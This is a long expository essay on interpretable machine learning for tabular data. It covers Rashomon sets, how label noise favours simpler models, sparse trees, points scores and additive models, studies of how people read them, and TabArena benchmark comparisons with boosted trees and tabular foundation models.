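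The tolerance is also large. In Breiman's breast cancer comparison, the single tree made twice as many errors as the forest, but the three-point gap would count as similar performance here. When the rarer outcome makes up 5% of cases or less, an extremely simple but useless rule, which predicts the common outcome for everybody, belongs to the Rashomon set even if the best model is perfect.

### What a ratio of one in 10³⁹ means

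Semenova and her co-authors classed ratios of one in 10⁴² or less as small. At one in 10³⁹, which they classed as large, the random-draw formula requires about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 3 × 10²³ full trees of depth four and 4 × 10⁴⁷ of depth five. If small trees were a random draw, the theorem would therefore guarantee nothing at depth four, where trees have 16 leaves, and the analyst would have to use trees of depth five, which have 32.

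Most of this rarity probably comes from badly labelled leaves. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, which can be labelled in 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) ways when the outcome is yes or no. For a given set of splits, usually only one labelling gives every leaf the majority outcome among its training rows. If that were the only good labelling, the ratio would be about three in 10³⁹ even if every choice of splits worked. The largest measured ratios are close to this figure, so on those data sets a sizeable share of randomly chosen splits must have given good trees once the leaves had sensible labels.

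An analyst could leave the badly labelled trees out of the class, since no learning algorithm would choose them. On the same assumption, a ratio of one in 10³⁹ then rises to about one in three, and 13 random draws are enough for a 99.5% chance of a good tree. The data and the good trees are the same in both calculations, but the required number of simple models falls from 5 × 10³⁹ to 13. (The 13 would still be trees with 128 leaves, which are hard to read.)

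The features in a dataset also affect the ratio. Semenova removed features from a Wisconsin breast cancer dataset one at a time, starting with the least informative. The ratio rose until about six features were left and then fell. Adding columns of random numbers to those six lowered the ratio, and adding copies of the six to the full dataset raised it. The ratio changed in both cases even though the random columns removed no simple models and the copies added no information.

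Semenova also proves a theorem to the same effect for decision trees. It assumes that every tree with at least one good feature belongs to the Rashomon set. But the class also includes each tree with all its labels reversed, which is wrong exactly where the original is right. Both trees can belong to the set only if the cut-off allows an error rate of 50% or more. The assumption therefore fails for any useful cut-off, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

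### Similar scores as a cheap indicator

Semenova and her co-authors present the theorems mainly as a guide to when a search is worthwhile. The dissertation concedes that an analyst cannot check whether the true Rashomon set contains a simple model, because that depends on performance in the whole population, but suggests that the possibility may encourage people to look. Estimating a Rashomon ratio also takes a lot of computation, so Semenova and her co-authors propose a rule of thumb. If several different algorithms all score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large and a search for a simpler model may be worthwhile.

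Similar scores also occurred with small Rashomon ratios, which makes this rule a weaker test of the ratio. The dissertation suggests that models may also perform well when the ratio is small because of the amount of data and the quality of the features. This hardly matters to most analysts, who want a simple model and have no use for a large ratio in itself.

Which algorithms are compared matters more. If logistic regression scores as well as boosted trees, the analyst already has a fairly simple model that is as accurate as a black box, and no theorem is needed to show that one exists. The analyst then only needs to search for a version with fewer features or rounder weights. But if only forests, boosted trees and neural networks score alike, they may all have learned the same complicated pattern, so their similar scores are much weaker evidence that a readable model could match them.

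Algorithms can also score similarly because they all miss the same pattern. In the earlier example of borrowers who default after changing either job or address but not both, logistic regression and CART would probably each score about 50%, even though a four-leaf tree predicts every default.

Fast search methods such as PRAXIS have made this rule of thumb less necessary, because an analyst with a moderately sized table can search for good sparse trees directly. The rule is more useful where the search is still slow, as it can be for points scores with whole-number weights or for trees on tables with millions of rows. Even there, finding no accurate small tree does not rule out a good additive model.

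## Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

The theorems about large Rashomon sets do not explain why data on loans or re-arrests should have large sets in the first place. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova and colleagues argue that the cause is noise in the outcomes. Whether a former prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on events still to come, such as whether he finds a job. Two people with identical records can therefore have different outcomes. The argument leads from noise to simple models in four steps:

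1. Noise raises the variance of the loss. There is a proof of this for several kinds of noise.
2. Higher variance widens the gap between training and test performance. The proof covers only an upper limit on the gap, but an experiment on four data sets measures the gap itself.
3. The analyst notices the gap and chooses a simpler model class. This is a description of how careful analysts behave, supported by a simulation.
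4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio. There is a proof for decision trees under certain assumptions, and measurements on 19 data sets.

The analyst ends up with a simpler class of models that predicts new cases at least as well as the original class. If a large share of the models in the simpler class are good, they may include an even simpler model.

### What flipped labels do to the loss

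The simplest kind of noise flips each yes-or-no outcome with the same probability ρ, which is below one half. If a model has a 10% error rate and ρ is 0.2, its error rate rises to 26% after the flips. That total includes the 8% of all cases that the model already got wrong and whose labels stayed the same, plus the 18% that it used to get right and whose labels flipped.

If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, a model with error rate L has a loss variance of L(1 − L). Here the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.26, so the variance rises from 0.09 to about 0.192. The variance rises for any model that is right more than half the time, because label flips push its error rate towards 50%, where the variance is highest. Semenova and colleagues also prove the result when some people's labels are more likely to flip than others', provided that the added noise raises everyone's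 flip probability by the same amount.

In general, a model's error rate after the flips is

(1 − ρ)L + ρ(1 − L) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

The difference between two models with error rates L₁ and L₂ is therefore

(1 − 2ρ)(L₁ − L₂)

With ρ at 0.2, every difference in error rate shrinks to 60% of its original size. A second model's error rate rises from 15% to 29%, so its gap to the first model narrows from five points to three. With ρ at 0.4, the gap would be one point. An analyst who scores both models on the same test cases needs nearly three times as many cases to detect a three-point gap as a five-point one.

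However, the noise never changes the order of the models, and a large lead stays large. A complex model that leads by 50 points without noise still leads by 30 with it.

How much the smaller gap matters depends on where the noise comes from. If defaults are partly random, three points is the real difference, and a lender with 100,000 applicants makes 3,000 more wrong decisions with the worse model. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the worse model actually makes 5,000 more mistakes, but the faulty test labels make the difference look like 3,000.

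Semenova and colleagues report that real data sets have between 8% and 38.5% label noise. But at least three of the five works they cite for this range are about image collections, where noise usually means that someone mislabelled a picture. The range is therefore weak evidence about how much chance affects defaults and re-arrests.

### A fixed tolerance admits more models

Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the analyst keeps the same model class. Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets and used TreeFARMS to list the good trees of depth four, repeating each noise level 25 times. On average, both the number of good trees and the number of different prediction patterns rose with the noise.

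This happens partly because noise shrinks the differences between models. A tolerance of three points excludes a model that is five points behind the best one. After 20% of the labels flip, that model is three points behind and falls within the tolerance. When a fraction ρ of the labels flip, a tolerance of θ on the noisy labels is equivalent to θ/(1 − 2ρ) on the original ones. Reducing the tolerance from three points to 1.8 would therefore give the same set as before, over the whole population.

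A percentage tolerance grows even faster, because noise also raises the best loss. Five per cent of a 10% error rate is 0.5 points. If noise raises the error rate to 26%, five per cent of it is 1.3 points, equivalent to about 2.2 points on the original labels.

The predictions of models in the set also tended to differ more. Semenova and colleagues measured this with pattern diversity, the average share of rows on which two prediction patterns differ. It rose on most data sets but stayed about the same on FICO, probably because those data were already noisy. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

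### How the analyst responds to overfitting

With 1,000 training cases, chance moves the training error by about 0.9 points either way for a model with a 10% error rate, and by about 1.4 points for a model with a 26% error rate. A learning algorithm picks the model with the lowest training error, which is often low partly by chance. The chosen model therefore tends to do worse on new cases than its training error suggests, and more noise tends to widen the gap.

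The theorem puts a limit on this effect. With 99% probability, no model in the true Rashomon set has a population loss that exceeds its training loss by more than

2A/(3n) + √(2σ²A/n)

Here n is the number of training cases, σ² is the largest loss variance in the set, and A is the natural logarithm of 100 times the number of models in the set. With 1,000 cases and 10,000 models in the set, the limit rises from 5.9 to 8.2 points as σ² increases from 0.09 to 0.192. The limit can rise without the actual gap rising, so the experiment by Semenova and colleagues is more direct evidence. When they fixed the depth of CART trees and added noise, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened.

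They then simulated the analyst's response with cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. As the noise increased, the best tree depth fell. They ran the same test on boosted ensembles of 5 to 150 trees, and the best number of trees fell too.

The result for boosted trees shows a weakness in the argument. Any stronger regularisation, meaning any tighter limit or penalty on complexity, counts as a move to a simpler class, but an ensemble cut from 100 trees to 30 is still too complex for anyone to read. Random forests reduce variance by averaging many trees, so adding trees makes a forest steadier but no easier to read. In Breiman's hepatitis example, which had only 155 patients and an uncertain outcome, the forest beat logistic regression using all 19 measurements by 5.1 points.

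So noise gives the analyst a reason to control overfitting, and using a readable model is only one way to do that. A fair test compares the readable model with a well-regularised ensemble, since beating an overfitted one proves little.

### Why smaller classes have larger ratios

To test whether simpler classes have larger ratios, Semenova and colleagues measured the ratios for trees of depth one to seven on 14 data sets and for linear models with one to four features on six. The ratios fell as the classes became more complex.

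The proof for trees uses the earlier point that most trees are bad because their leaves have the wrong labels. A tree has 16 possible labellings at depth two, 256 at depth three and 65,536 at depth four, so if only one labelling works for each choice of splits, the share of good trees drops quickly with depth.

To guarantee this, the proof assumes that every leaf of every good tree classifies at least θn more training cases correctly than incorrectly. Semenova and colleagues say that data typically satisfy this assumption, but it cannot hold for large trees. A tree with a 30% error rate classifies 70% of cases correctly, a difference of 40% of the cases. If the tolerance θ is 1%, the tree can have at most 40 leaves, but a full tree of depth six has 64. More noise lowers the maximum. Like the earlier theorem about good features, the proof also assumes that one useful feature is enough to make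 a sensibly labelled tree good. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof.

Semenova and colleagues also prove that noise raises the ratio in ridge regression, but their theorem covers noise in the features, such as measurement error. On average, such noise has the same effect as a larger penalty constant C. In the earlier ridge example, the ellipse of good weights had an area of 0.063. Suppose C is 5 and the class contains all weights whose penalty is at most 10. These weights form a circle with an area of 6.28, so the ratio is 1%. If noise doubles C to 10, the ellipse shrinks to 0.056 and the circle to 3.14. The ratio rises to 1.8%, even though there are fewer good models.

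### Predicting simplicity from the level of noise

The 2023 argument does not say how much simpler a model can become. *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (2024) tries to answer this for models that an algorithm chooses by minimising the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf or rule. With flipped labels, the algorithm minimises

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L + λR

where R is the number of leaves. Removing the constant ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ gives

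L + λR/(1 − 2ρ)

Noise therefore has the same effect as a larger penalty. With λ at 0.01 and ρ at 0.2, an extra leaf must reduce the original error by about 1.7 percentage points, instead of one, to be worth including. The best tree stays the same size or gets smaller. The theorem holds for any model class, including penalised ensembles.

Boner and colleagues tested this on eight recidivism and credit data sets, flipping up to 30% of the labels. Because the theorem concerns the average over all possible flips, they joined 250 noisy copies of each data set and fitted one tree to the combined data. The trees lost leaves much as the formula predicted, while their accuracy on test data without added noise hardly changed. This is good evidence that very small trees are nearly as accurate as larger sparse trees on these data, but the experiment did not include black-box models.

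The phrase "without learning" in the title somewhat overstates the result. The formula gives the change in the penalty, but to convert that into a number of leaves, Boner and colleagues trained trees on the original labels. An analyst whose data are already noisy doesn't have cleaner labels to train on. The analyst also can't infer ρ from error rates, because an error rate of 26% could come from a good model and 20% flipped labels, or from a poor model and perfect labels.

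The trees in the Rashomon sets also became smaller, but their number for nine real data sets fell from 905 without added noise to 417 with 30% noise. When the model class has a leaf penalty, noise loosens the tolerance but also makes the penalty stricter, so the set can shrink.

### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin divides machine learning problems into two kinds, noisy and non-noisy. In a non-noisy problem, such as detecting whether a picture contains a chair, the features determine the outcome. In a noisy problem, such as predicting re-arrest or illness, the outcome is partly random even when all the features are known. She thinks the two kinds differ enough to count as separate subfields. On her account, researchers who worked on images saw large gains from complex neural networks, while those who worked on noisy tabular data found that every sophisticated method scored about the same.

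Rudin writes that neural networks have not made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". She is slightly more cautious in the abstract of her 2024 talk, *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, where she writes that in many cases adding complexity "simply cannot work".

Noise sets a floor on error that no model can beat. If 20% of labels flip at random, even a model that matches the underlying rule exactly has a 20% error rate. But a readable model with a 26% error rate is six points above that floor, and a more complex model could close some of the gap. To show that networks cannot do better, one would also have to show that the readable model is already close to the floor. Rudin's statement of the theory includes a condition of this kind, that the simpler class must be able to represent the complex one sufficiently well. Noise alone doesn't guarantee this. Her statement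 is also a prediction that can be tested against benchmark results for networks pretrained on many tables.

The amount of noise in a problem is separate from the complexity of its underlying rule. If borrowers default exactly when they have changed either job or address, but not both, the problem has no noise and a four-leaf tree solves it. Predicting the next word of a sentence is noisy by her definition, yet very large networks do it best.

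Noise can also vary within one dataset. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have a 40% chance of a flipped outcome and the other half have none, for an average of 20%. A five-point accuracy gap between two models would shrink to one point if the less accurate model's extra mistakes were all among the unpredictable borrowers, but would stay at five if they were all among the predictable ones. A complex model could therefore keep its full advantage on some groups of people even when the data as a whole look very noisy.

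### Noise that better data would remove

How much randomness remains in the outcomes depends on which features are measured. If the lender in the job-and-address example records only job changes, no model can predict the outcomes better than a coin toss. Adding the address column makes them completely predictable.

*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) treats unobserved variables as a separate cause of the Rashomon effect because adding rows to a dataset cannot supply a variable that was never recorded. More rows do make it easier to tell the existing models apart, although this does not establish whether the accuracy gap grows. In the New York electrical project, some of the apparent noise came from the faulty records that engineers helped repair.

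Boner and colleagues advise policymakers to assume that the best methods are already near the maximum performance for "these types of data". That assumption may not hold if a hospital adds raw heart traces or doctors' notes to its table. The additions may remove some of the noise, and a neural network may be able to use them where a short list of rules cannot.

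## How interpretable models for tabular data are built, and how readable they are

Even if noise makes an accurate simple model likely to exist, an algorithm still has to find it and a person has to be able to read it. Most interpretable models for tabular data are sparse decision trees, rule lists, points scores or additive models. Researchers now have good algorithms for building all of them but have run comparatively few experiments on how well people can use these models.

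### Sparse trees and rule lists

Newer algorithms search all possible trees for the one that minimises the error rate plus a penalty of λ for each leaf, whereas CART never goes back to fix a bad split.

GOSDT, the algorithm behind the seven-leaf FICO tree, does this by branch and bound. Like TreeFARMS, it discards any unfinished tree that cannot lead to a good enough complete tree. GOSDT uses the score of the best complete tree found so far as its cut-off.

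Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree so far has four leaves and an error rate of 0.26, for a score of 0.30. The search then reaches an unfinished tree with seven leaves. The predictions in some of those leaves are already settled, and those leaves misclassify 24% of all rows. Even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes, the score will be at least 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, so the algorithm can discard this tree and every larger tree grown from it. The penalty also rules out many splits in advance, because a leaf that misclassifies fewer than 1% of the rows never needs splitting.

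When the search finishes, it has proved that no tree scores better on the training data. CART provides no such proof, so an analyst who gets a poor tree from it can't tell whether the problem is the algorithm or small trees in general. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), gives an example from the Monk 2 benchmark, in which CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.4%, while GOSDT produced one with nine leaves and 73.2%. This is a single data set, and the survey uses it to illustrate CART's weakness.

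GOSDT took 8.1 seconds on the FICO data, according to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues. In 2021, the survey put the practical limit for such algorithms at thousands of rows and tens of yes-or-no features, for a search of about ten minutes. Numerical columns greatly increase the work, because GOSDT turns each one into yes-or-no questions with a threshold between every two neighbouring values. An income column with 1,000 different values becomes 999 features. Using fewer thresholds saves time but may exclude the best tree.

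A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only. If the first rule fits a person, the list gives a prediction; otherwise it moves on to the next rule. CORELS, an algorithm that matched COMPAS with three rules, minimises the error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule. According to seminar slides from appliedAI, a German AI organisation, it uses branch and bound to choose from a set of rules collected beforehand, and the limiting factor is the number of features, at around 30.

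### Points scores

Rudin and colleagues reproduce a score that doctors can use to screen patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops and starts during sleep:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

Patients with more than one point may need a diagnostic test. A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 31 has 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 points, so the doctor would refer her. Without high blood pressure she would have 0 points, so the doctor would not refer her.

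To build a score like this from data, an algorithm minimises the loss plus a penalty for each feature used, and every weight must be a small whole number, for example between −10 and 10. Ten features already give 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible scores.

Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, the obvious shortcut, can discard small weights that together have a large effect. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model whose two largest weights are 5.3 and 6.1 and whose other weights range from 0.05 to 0.31. Rounding turns the two largest into 5 and 6 and the rest into zeros. If twenty of the small weights average 0.25, rounding them lowers the score of someone to whom all twenty apply by 5, almost as much as one of the large weights.

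RiskSLIM searches the whole-number weights directly. Standard software for whole-number problems needs a loss made of flat pieces, but the logistic loss is curved, so RiskSLIM approximates it from below with planes that touch the curve. Each time the software finds a candidate set of weights, RiskSLIM calculates their true loss and adds a plane that touches the curve at that point. This makes the approximation more accurate near those weights, and the process repeats until the algorithm can prove that no other score is better. It takes up to an hour for thousands of rows and tens of features.

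An hour is a long wait for a doctor who wants to change a constraint and try again. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues report that FasterRisk, a later algorithm, handles most reasonably sized problems in minutes. It finds a collection of accurate scores, so the doctor can choose among them without starting a new search.

### Adding up curves

An additive model for a yes-or-no outcome has the form

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

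Here β₀ is a constant, each f is a curve for one feature, and the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". Take a made-up model of loan default with three features and a constant of −1.5. To score a borrower, a loan officer reads one value off each curve:

| Feature | Borrower's value | Curve value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 80% | +0.9 |
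| Time since last late payment | 1 year | +0.6 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 years | −0.4 |

The log-odds is −1.5 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.4. The probability of default is 1/(1 + e^0.4), or about 40%. If the borrower pays off enough debt to use only 30% of the limit, where the curve is at −0.3, the log-odds falls to −1.6 and the probability to 17%.

The same repayment would lower a safer borrower's risk by far fewer percentage points. Someone with a log-odds of −4 would go from a 1.8% risk to 0.5%. The curve gives the change in log-odds, but the change in probability also depends on the borrower's other features.

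Explainable boosting machines draw these curves with boosted trees. The algorithm starts with flat curves and fits a tiny tree to the current errors, using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the first curve, recalculates the errors, and does the same for each remaining feature in turn. It repeats this cycle many times. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but each tree uses one feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to a single curve. In an ordinary boosted ensemble, each tree can mix several features, so the total can't be reduced to one curve per feature.

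Single-feature curves cannot represent how one feature's effect depends on another, so the algorithm can add terms for pairs of features, shown as heat maps. The 23 FICO features form 253 pairs. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes a method called FAST, which fits the single-feature curves first and then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error.

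Neural additive models replace the trees with a small neural network for each feature and train all the networks together. Each network has only one input, so a plot of its output shows everything it does, even though no one can read its weights. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) also includes terms for pairs of features, since a model without them may predict less accurately than a more complicated one.

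Pair terms make a model harder to read. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), showing the effect of the hour of day in a bike rental model with pair terms takes one curve and seven heat maps. The paper's alternative, CALM, has two curves for the hour, one for working days and one for days off. On these data, CALM closed 83% of the accuracy gap between the model with single curves and the model with pair terms. But the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, so moving from one hour to the next can make the prediction jump in a way that the hour's own curves don't show. A dotted line on the plot indicates this.

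### Equally accurate models with different curves

Suppose two credit bureaus each report a borrower's number of late payments, and their counts are always equal. One additive model adds 0.4 to the log-odds of default for each late payment reported by the first bureau and ignores the second bureau's count. Another adds 0.9 for each late payment reported by the first bureau and subtracts 0.5 for each one reported by the second. The two models make the same prediction for every borrower, but someone reading the second model's curves could conclude that late payments reported by the second bureau make default less likely.

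The columns need not be identical for this to happen. It is enough that some curve h₁ of one feature is approximately a sum of curves of the others:

h₁(x₁) ≈ h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p)

An algorithm can then add any multiple of h₁ to the first feature's curve and subtract the same multiple of each other h from its own feature's curve, and the predictions will barely change. The ridge regression example, in which two nearly identical features stretched the Rashomon set into a long, thin ellipsoid, is a special case where the curves are straight lines.

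Zhang and colleagues showed the problem on simulated data. Three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, directly affected the outcome, and X₅ was roughly the square of another feature, X₃. A neural additive model with the three correct features had a typical test error of 0.528. When they replaced X₅ with X₃, the error was 0.539. The scores varied by about 0.01 across five runs, so an analyst could hardly tell the models apart by their error, even though the second one left out a direct cause.

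Some algorithms penalise correlated curves, which gives more stable results. But if two features are identical, these algorithms keep one of them arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues think the best option for now is to show experts several good models and let them choose. An additive model's curves show exactly how it calculates its predictions, but they are much weaker evidence about what causes people to default.

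### What people do with readable models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models almost always gave the same prediction, so only the presentation differed.

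In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what their model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On average, people would have done better to accept the model's predicted price.

The researchers also tested whether people could spot a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. It disappeared in an experiment where 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model. It came back in the last experiment, with 800 people,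 but not among those who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout.

However, the researchers found the model's weakness by reading its weights, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit it. Seeing the weights helped specialists who were looking for faults in the model, even though it distracted laypeople who were pricing one apartment at a time.

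Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, surveyed 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, which was either a decision tree or a linear regression. They guessed each model's output for one student or house and named its most important feature overall. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models on either task. Participants also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

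The survey is a weak test of whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. Everyone, including the people given the black box, saw which features were most important overall, so the answer to one task was already on the screen. The other task was a single yes-or-no guess per model, which a person could get right half the time by chance.

A decision tree makes it easy to follow one case, but it is apparently a poor way to show which features matter overall. Of the 76 people who named the most important feature in the housing tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third. Of the 84 people who saw the linear regression, 71 agreed on one feature. Bell and colleagues report that many people picked whatever was at the top or bottom of the tree, even though the instructions explained feature importance.

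The 2026 paper on CALM also reports a user study in which 25 people answered questions more accurately from CALM's curves than from heat maps. This is some evidence that pair terms are hard to read, although the sample is small and the researchers were testing their own method.

### How large a readable model can be

Each of these model types includes some models that nobody would want to read. The table below shows how much work it would take to read a few of them, assuming a balanced tree and an additive model that uses the 23 FICO features.

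| Model | To follow one prediction | To see the effect of one feature | To read the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of three rules | Up to 3 checks | Repeat the checks | 3 rules |
| Tree with 500 leaves | About 9 questions | Follow a new path | 500 paths |
| Additive model with 60 pair terms | Add 83 values | 1 curve and about 5 heat maps | 83 plots |
| Linear model with 10,000 features | Add up to 10,000 terms | 1 weight | 10,000 weights |

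A borrower could easily follow one path through the 500-leaf tree, but a regulator would struggle to learn from it how the lender treats people in general. In the linear model, the effect of one fewer late payment is easy to work out, but reading all the weights at one per second would take nearly three hours. Even in the three-rule list, the last rule can be misleading on its own, because it covers only people whom the first two rules don't fit.

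The number of leaves can also make a model look more complicated than it is. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains how to rewrite an additive model as a tree when each feature's curve is a series of steps. If three features have 5, 10 and 10 steps, the additive model consists of 25 numbers and a constant, but the tree can have 5 × 10 × 10 = 500 leaves. A tree with 500 leaves can therefore be easy to read if someone rewrites it as an additive model.

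Rudin, Zhong and colleagues cite a theorem that any boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. To build it, one attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, adding up the predictions along each path. Ten trees with four leaves each can produce a tree with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, which is no easier to read than the ensemble. So if every decision tree counts as interpretable, whatever its size, interpretable models match the accuracy of boosted trees by definition.

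Rudin, Zhong and colleagues use the theorem to argue that small trees are nearly as accurate as complex models. The theorem alone doesn't establish this stronger claim, because the equivalent tree may be enormous.

An additive model can also be a black box, because a single term that uses all 23 FICO features could be any function of them. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes additive models with terms for three or more features and raises the question of when to stop adding such terms.

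Researchers disagree about whether pair terms make a model less interpretable. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines, which can include pair terms, as "fully interpretable to human users". The CALM paper treats interpretability as a matter of degree and argues that pair terms reduce it. On the same data, someone who accepts pair terms will usually measure a smaller accuracy gap than someone who allows only single-feature curves.

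Defenders of interpretable models reply that no single limit could suit everyone. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints chosen for its domain to make it easier to understand. They compare this to measures of performance, which also vary by problem. A doctor who has to memorise a score needs a few small whole numbers, while a medical researcher may prefer to study curves for many features. The shortest model isn't always the best one to read. A lender, for example, might want separate small models for length of credit and history of default, with another model to combine them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* goes further and considers choosing among equally accurate additive models to suit the individual user.

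This is a reasonable answer, and the apartment experiments support it, since the same weights helped one group and distracted another. But it makes the claim about accuracy harder to test. Rudin and colleagues expect analysts to keep refining their definition of interpretability as they work, which is sensible when a hospital develops a model with its doctors. In a comparison with black boxes, though, an analyst could keep relaxing the definition until an accurate model qualified.

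A fair comparison has to specify the reader, the task and the maximum model size before anyone sees the results. Rudin's index card would serve as a size limit. The sleep apnoea score and the seven-leaf FICO tree would fit on one, but an additive model with 60 heat maps would not.

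## The accuracy gap on benchmark tables of data

A comparison on one data set can find a small accuracy gap by luck, or because the researcher chose a convenient one. Benchmarks reduce this risk by running many methods on dozens of tables under the same rules. On TabArena, a public leaderboard of 51 tables, readable additive models do somewhat worse than carefully tuned boosted trees when the outcome is a category. Both are now well behind tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables.

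### How the black boxes work

Boosted trees predict by adding up many small corrections. Suppose a lender wants to predict how many days late each borrower will pay. The algorithm starts by predicting the average, say 20 days, for everyone. One borrower was 50 days late, so the error is 30. The algorithm then fits a small tree to all the errors, and this borrower falls in a leaf where the average error is 24. Adding a tenth of that raises the prediction to 22.4 and leaves an error of 27.6 for the next tree. For a yes-or-no outcome, the algorithm adjusts the log-odds, and each tree fits the differences between the outcomes (1 or 0) and the current probabilities. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular versions. Explainable boosting machines also add up small corrections, but each correction uses only one or two features.

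Deep networks pass the features through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and changes each sum in a simple way, for example by setting negative values to zero. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps that lower the loss. TabM, one of the strongest methods of this kind, trains many networks that share most of their weights and averages their predictions.

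A tabular foundation model needs no training on the lender's own table. It takes past borrowers, with their outcomes, and a new applicant as a single input, and outputs a prediction. TabPFN introduced this approach and TabICL extended it to larger tables. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a company's report on its own models, describes how the pretraining works:

1. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, in which random functions compute some quantities from others.
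2. It picks some of the quantities as features and one as the outcome, and generates a table.
3. It hides the outcomes in some rows, and the network predicts them from the other rows.
4. Training adjusts the network to give the hidden outcomes a higher probability, and the program generates more tables.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a first training stage of 500,000 steps, each with 64 tables of 1,024 rows, for a total of 32 million tables.

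The pretraining pushes the network towards a particular average. Let D be the rows with known outcomes, x* a new row, y* its outcome, and φ one process that could have generated the table. The best possible prediction is

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

This integral averages the predictions of all the possible processes, giving more weight to those that fit the known rows. Suppose there are only two processes, and one gives an applicant a 20% risk of default while the other gives 60%. If the data on past borrowers make the first process three times as plausible as the second, the average is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. Nobody can compute the full integral, but a network trained on enough artificial tables can approximate it. Its accuracy on a real table depends on how closely that table resembles the artificial ones.

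Foundation models are black boxes. The larger Seldon model with published weights has about 213 million parameters, and each prediction also depends on the whole table of past borrowers.

### The TabArena leaderboard

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks for *TabArena* and kept 51. They required a real prediction task, between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and data that can sensibly be split at random into training and test rows. *Position*, a 2026 paper on evidence for state-of-the-art claims, counts 30 of these data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, eight with more than two classes and 13 with a numerical outcome.

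Erickson and colleagues try each tunable method with its default settings and 200 random alternatives. They choose among these by cross-validation and also test an ensemble that combines predictions from several settings. The developers of explainable boosting machines supplied the range of settings for their method, so it was probably not at a disadvantage.

TabArena's main score is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. A method wins a comparison if it has the lower test error, by any margin. If methods A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

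1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

The ratings below come from Cheng and colleagues' reproduction of the October 2026 leaderboard, which had 99 entries. The two foundation models use their default settings, and the other methods are tuned and ensembled. Improvability is the percentage by which a method's error would fall if the analyst switched to the best entry for each table.

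| Method | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 2,269 | 4.1 |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7 |
| TabM (deep network) | 1,441 | 1,476 | 18.6 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1 |
| APLR (adds piecewise-linear curves) | 1,237 | 1,036 | 23.8 |
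| Random forest | 1,185 | 1,183 | 25.0 |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1 |

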